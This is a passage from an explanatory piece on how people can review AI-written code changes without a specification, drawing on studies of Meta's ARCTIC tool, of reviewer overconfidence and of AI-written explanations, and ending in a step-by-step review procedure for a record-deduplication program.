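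Maddila and colleagues then studied 193 changes whose authors submitted a new version. The average drift score fell by 11.8 points between versions, and it fell by 5.76 points more when authors had seen the score. But those authors had chosen to use the new interface that displayed it, so they may have been more careful or had easier changes to fix. The statistical evidence is also borderline, with *p* = 0.026 on a one-sided test and 0.063 on another. The researchers also measured improvement with the same score the authors saw, so we can't tell whether the code came closer to what the authors wanted or only to what ARCTIC had inferred.

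Meta has attributed no defects to changes that authors reviewed themselves with ARCTIC, but people later reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of standard changes. The higher rate may reflect only a few reverts, since 78 authors a week were completing these reviews in late spring 2026, and one revert in 300 changes would give 0.33%. It is still a reason for caution, because changes that qualified for self-review should have been safer than average. A revert may also be the only visible sign that a change worked as written but nobody wanted it.

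### Intentions that the user never had

ARCTIC assumes that the owner had an intent that can be inferred. But the owner has never thought about capital letters, so a model's inference that the owner "wants addresses compared without regard to case" is neither right nor wrong about what the owner had in mind.

Ram and colleagues distinguish two ways for a system to handle details the user hasn't stated. In "confirm or correct", the system proposes what it thinks the user already has in mind, and any correction counts as an error. In "default and edit", the system fills in what the user left open, and the user can change it. An inferred rule about capitals is a default, but ARCTIC lists it alongside what the developer asked for.

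If the owner approves that rule, it has authority from then on. The approval isn't evidence that the model inferred correctly, since the owner might have approved the opposite rule just as readily. The 90% approval at Meta may therefore include both intents that developers recognized as their own and some that they adopted only when they saw them.

People will answer questions they have no real view on. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) observed this when a system asked users what they wanted to see in their feeds. It warns that systems can read too much into such answers and suggests letting people say they aren't sure. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) found that people noticed and questioned an agent's unstated decisions only after the agent had carried them out. Its tool, PISTA, therefore shows an editable list of decisions, such as how to treat missing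 values, before the agent acts.

No experiment seems to have measured how many inferred intents developers held before seeing them. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 participants compared pairs of AI responses, and the researchers sometimes presented the rejected response as the participant's own choice. Researchers could adapt this method to code by recording what developers say about an open detail, later showing them a summary that states the reverse, and counting how many approve it.

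Until somebody runs such a test, reviewers should trust an inferred intent only as far as they can trace it to something the user said. Inferred intents they can't trace are proposals, and it is better to ask the user about them with an example, such as Ana's two records.

### Whether explanations make reviewers less careful

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that authors may accept an authoritative-looking description without checking it. The closest test of this is *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026). In its experiment, 86 Python programmers read short functions, each with a postcondition written by a language model, and decided whether the postcondition correctly described the function. Some postconditions came with an English comment, which could be accurate, too strict, too loose or wrong.

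Reviewers accurately judged 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would get by guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. One incorrect postcondition was for a function that returns the numbers two lists share, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function should return [1], but the postcondition required [1, 1].

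The comments didn't help overall. Inaccurate comments cut the odds of a correct judgment by 42% compared with accurate ones, and they raised confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment. The participants compared a rule with code they had been told was correct, so the experiment didn't test whether they could spot code that a user wouldn't want. Spotting unwanted code is probably harder, because reviewers aren't shown what the user wants.

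Other experiments suggest that AI comments direct a reviewer's attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), some of 29 developers started from a review by ChatGPT. They kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly looked at the places it had pointed to, but they didn't find a greater number of serious problems than developers who worked alone. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) notes that they also saved no time. Today's models write better reviews, but reviewers could still miss problems that the comments don't point to. ARCTIC has a feature that is meant to highlight the parts of a change most in need of scrutiny. On 208 changes with known problems, its top five suggestions included the location of a real defect only 9.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the older AI reviewer.

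Longer explanations don't necessarily make people agree with an AI's recommendations more often. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 participants judged real pull requests with an AI recommendation and varying amounts of explanation. They trusted the system most when it gave full explanations, but agreed with it most often, 89.2% of the time, when it gave only review comments. The study didn't test whether explanations lead people to accept bad recommendations, so the extra agreement could be good or bad.

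There is also evidence that some reviewers take more care. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which reviewers took longer when they saw AI-written patches, because they felt responsible for checking them. The delay went away when the researchers collapsed the patches by default. But the extra time doesn't show that reviewers caught more errors.

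On balance, a wrong explanation can do real harm, and a correct one may help less than people expect. None of these experiments tested fluent summaries of whole changes, such as ARCTIC's, with some made deliberately wrong. That would be the most useful experiment to run next.

### A procedure for reviewing without a specification

The evidence supports a procedure that the owner's friend could follow for Program B. Researchers have tested some of the steps separately, but apparently never all of them together.

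The friend should read the owner's messages before the diff or the agent's description, and cross out anything the owner later replaced. ARCTIC's results suggest that a model can do much of this if the conversation has been saved. The order matters because someone who has already read the code may take the request to mean whatever the code does. The claimcheck tool got better results by hiding the request from the model that described a specification, but nobody seems to have tested the idea on human reviewers.

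Next, the friend lists the choices the agent made without being asked. To find them, the friend can ask the agent for its assumptions, have another model summarize the diff without seeing the conversation, or compare several programs written for the same request. For Program B, the list might look like this.

| Open question | What Program B does | Input that shows it | Possible harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
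| What happens to notes on deleted records? | Deletes them | R3 with its refund note, and R4 | Ben never gets his refund |
| What if two customers have no address? | Treats them as one person and deletes one | Two records with blank addresses | A customer disappears |
| Do capital letters matter? | Ignores them | R1 and R2 | The bookkeeper can't bill Ana's firm separately |
| Which record stays if both have the same year? | The first on the list | Two records from 2025, in either order | Ben's details may be out of date |

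Nobody has measured how complete such lists are.

The friend then runs the program on the inputs in the third column and shows the owner the results. Tools that search for changed behaviour can supply more inputs. This is the best-tested step. Fakhoury and colleagues found that programmers judged code much better when they were asked questions about examples. But their participants already knew what each program should do, while the owner may have to decide on the spot. The owner should therefore be able to answer "I don't mind".

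Each answer the owner accepts becomes a test. Ma and colleagues showed that rerunning earlier tests after every change, and retrying when one fails, preserves more of a program's behaviour. A sensible but untested addition would be to record whether the owner asked for the behaviour or merely accepted a default, so that a later agent can identify which tests it may question.

With little time, the friend should start with the choices that could do the most harm, especially harm that nobody would notice. Here those are the refund note and the blank addresses, because nobody would notice the missing records. Reviewers say they already work roughly this way. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 73.6% would probably accept, without further explanation, a low-risk AI-written cleanup that passed its tests, but only 5.4% would accept a change to security-sensitive code. It is unknown whether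 reviewing in this order catches more of the serious faults. The low hit rate of ARCTIC's suggestions is a reason not to leave the ranking entirely to a model.

The friend can also reduce the harm from anything the review misses. If Program B moves records to a second file instead of erasing them, the owner can still find Ben's refund note when Ben rings about his money.
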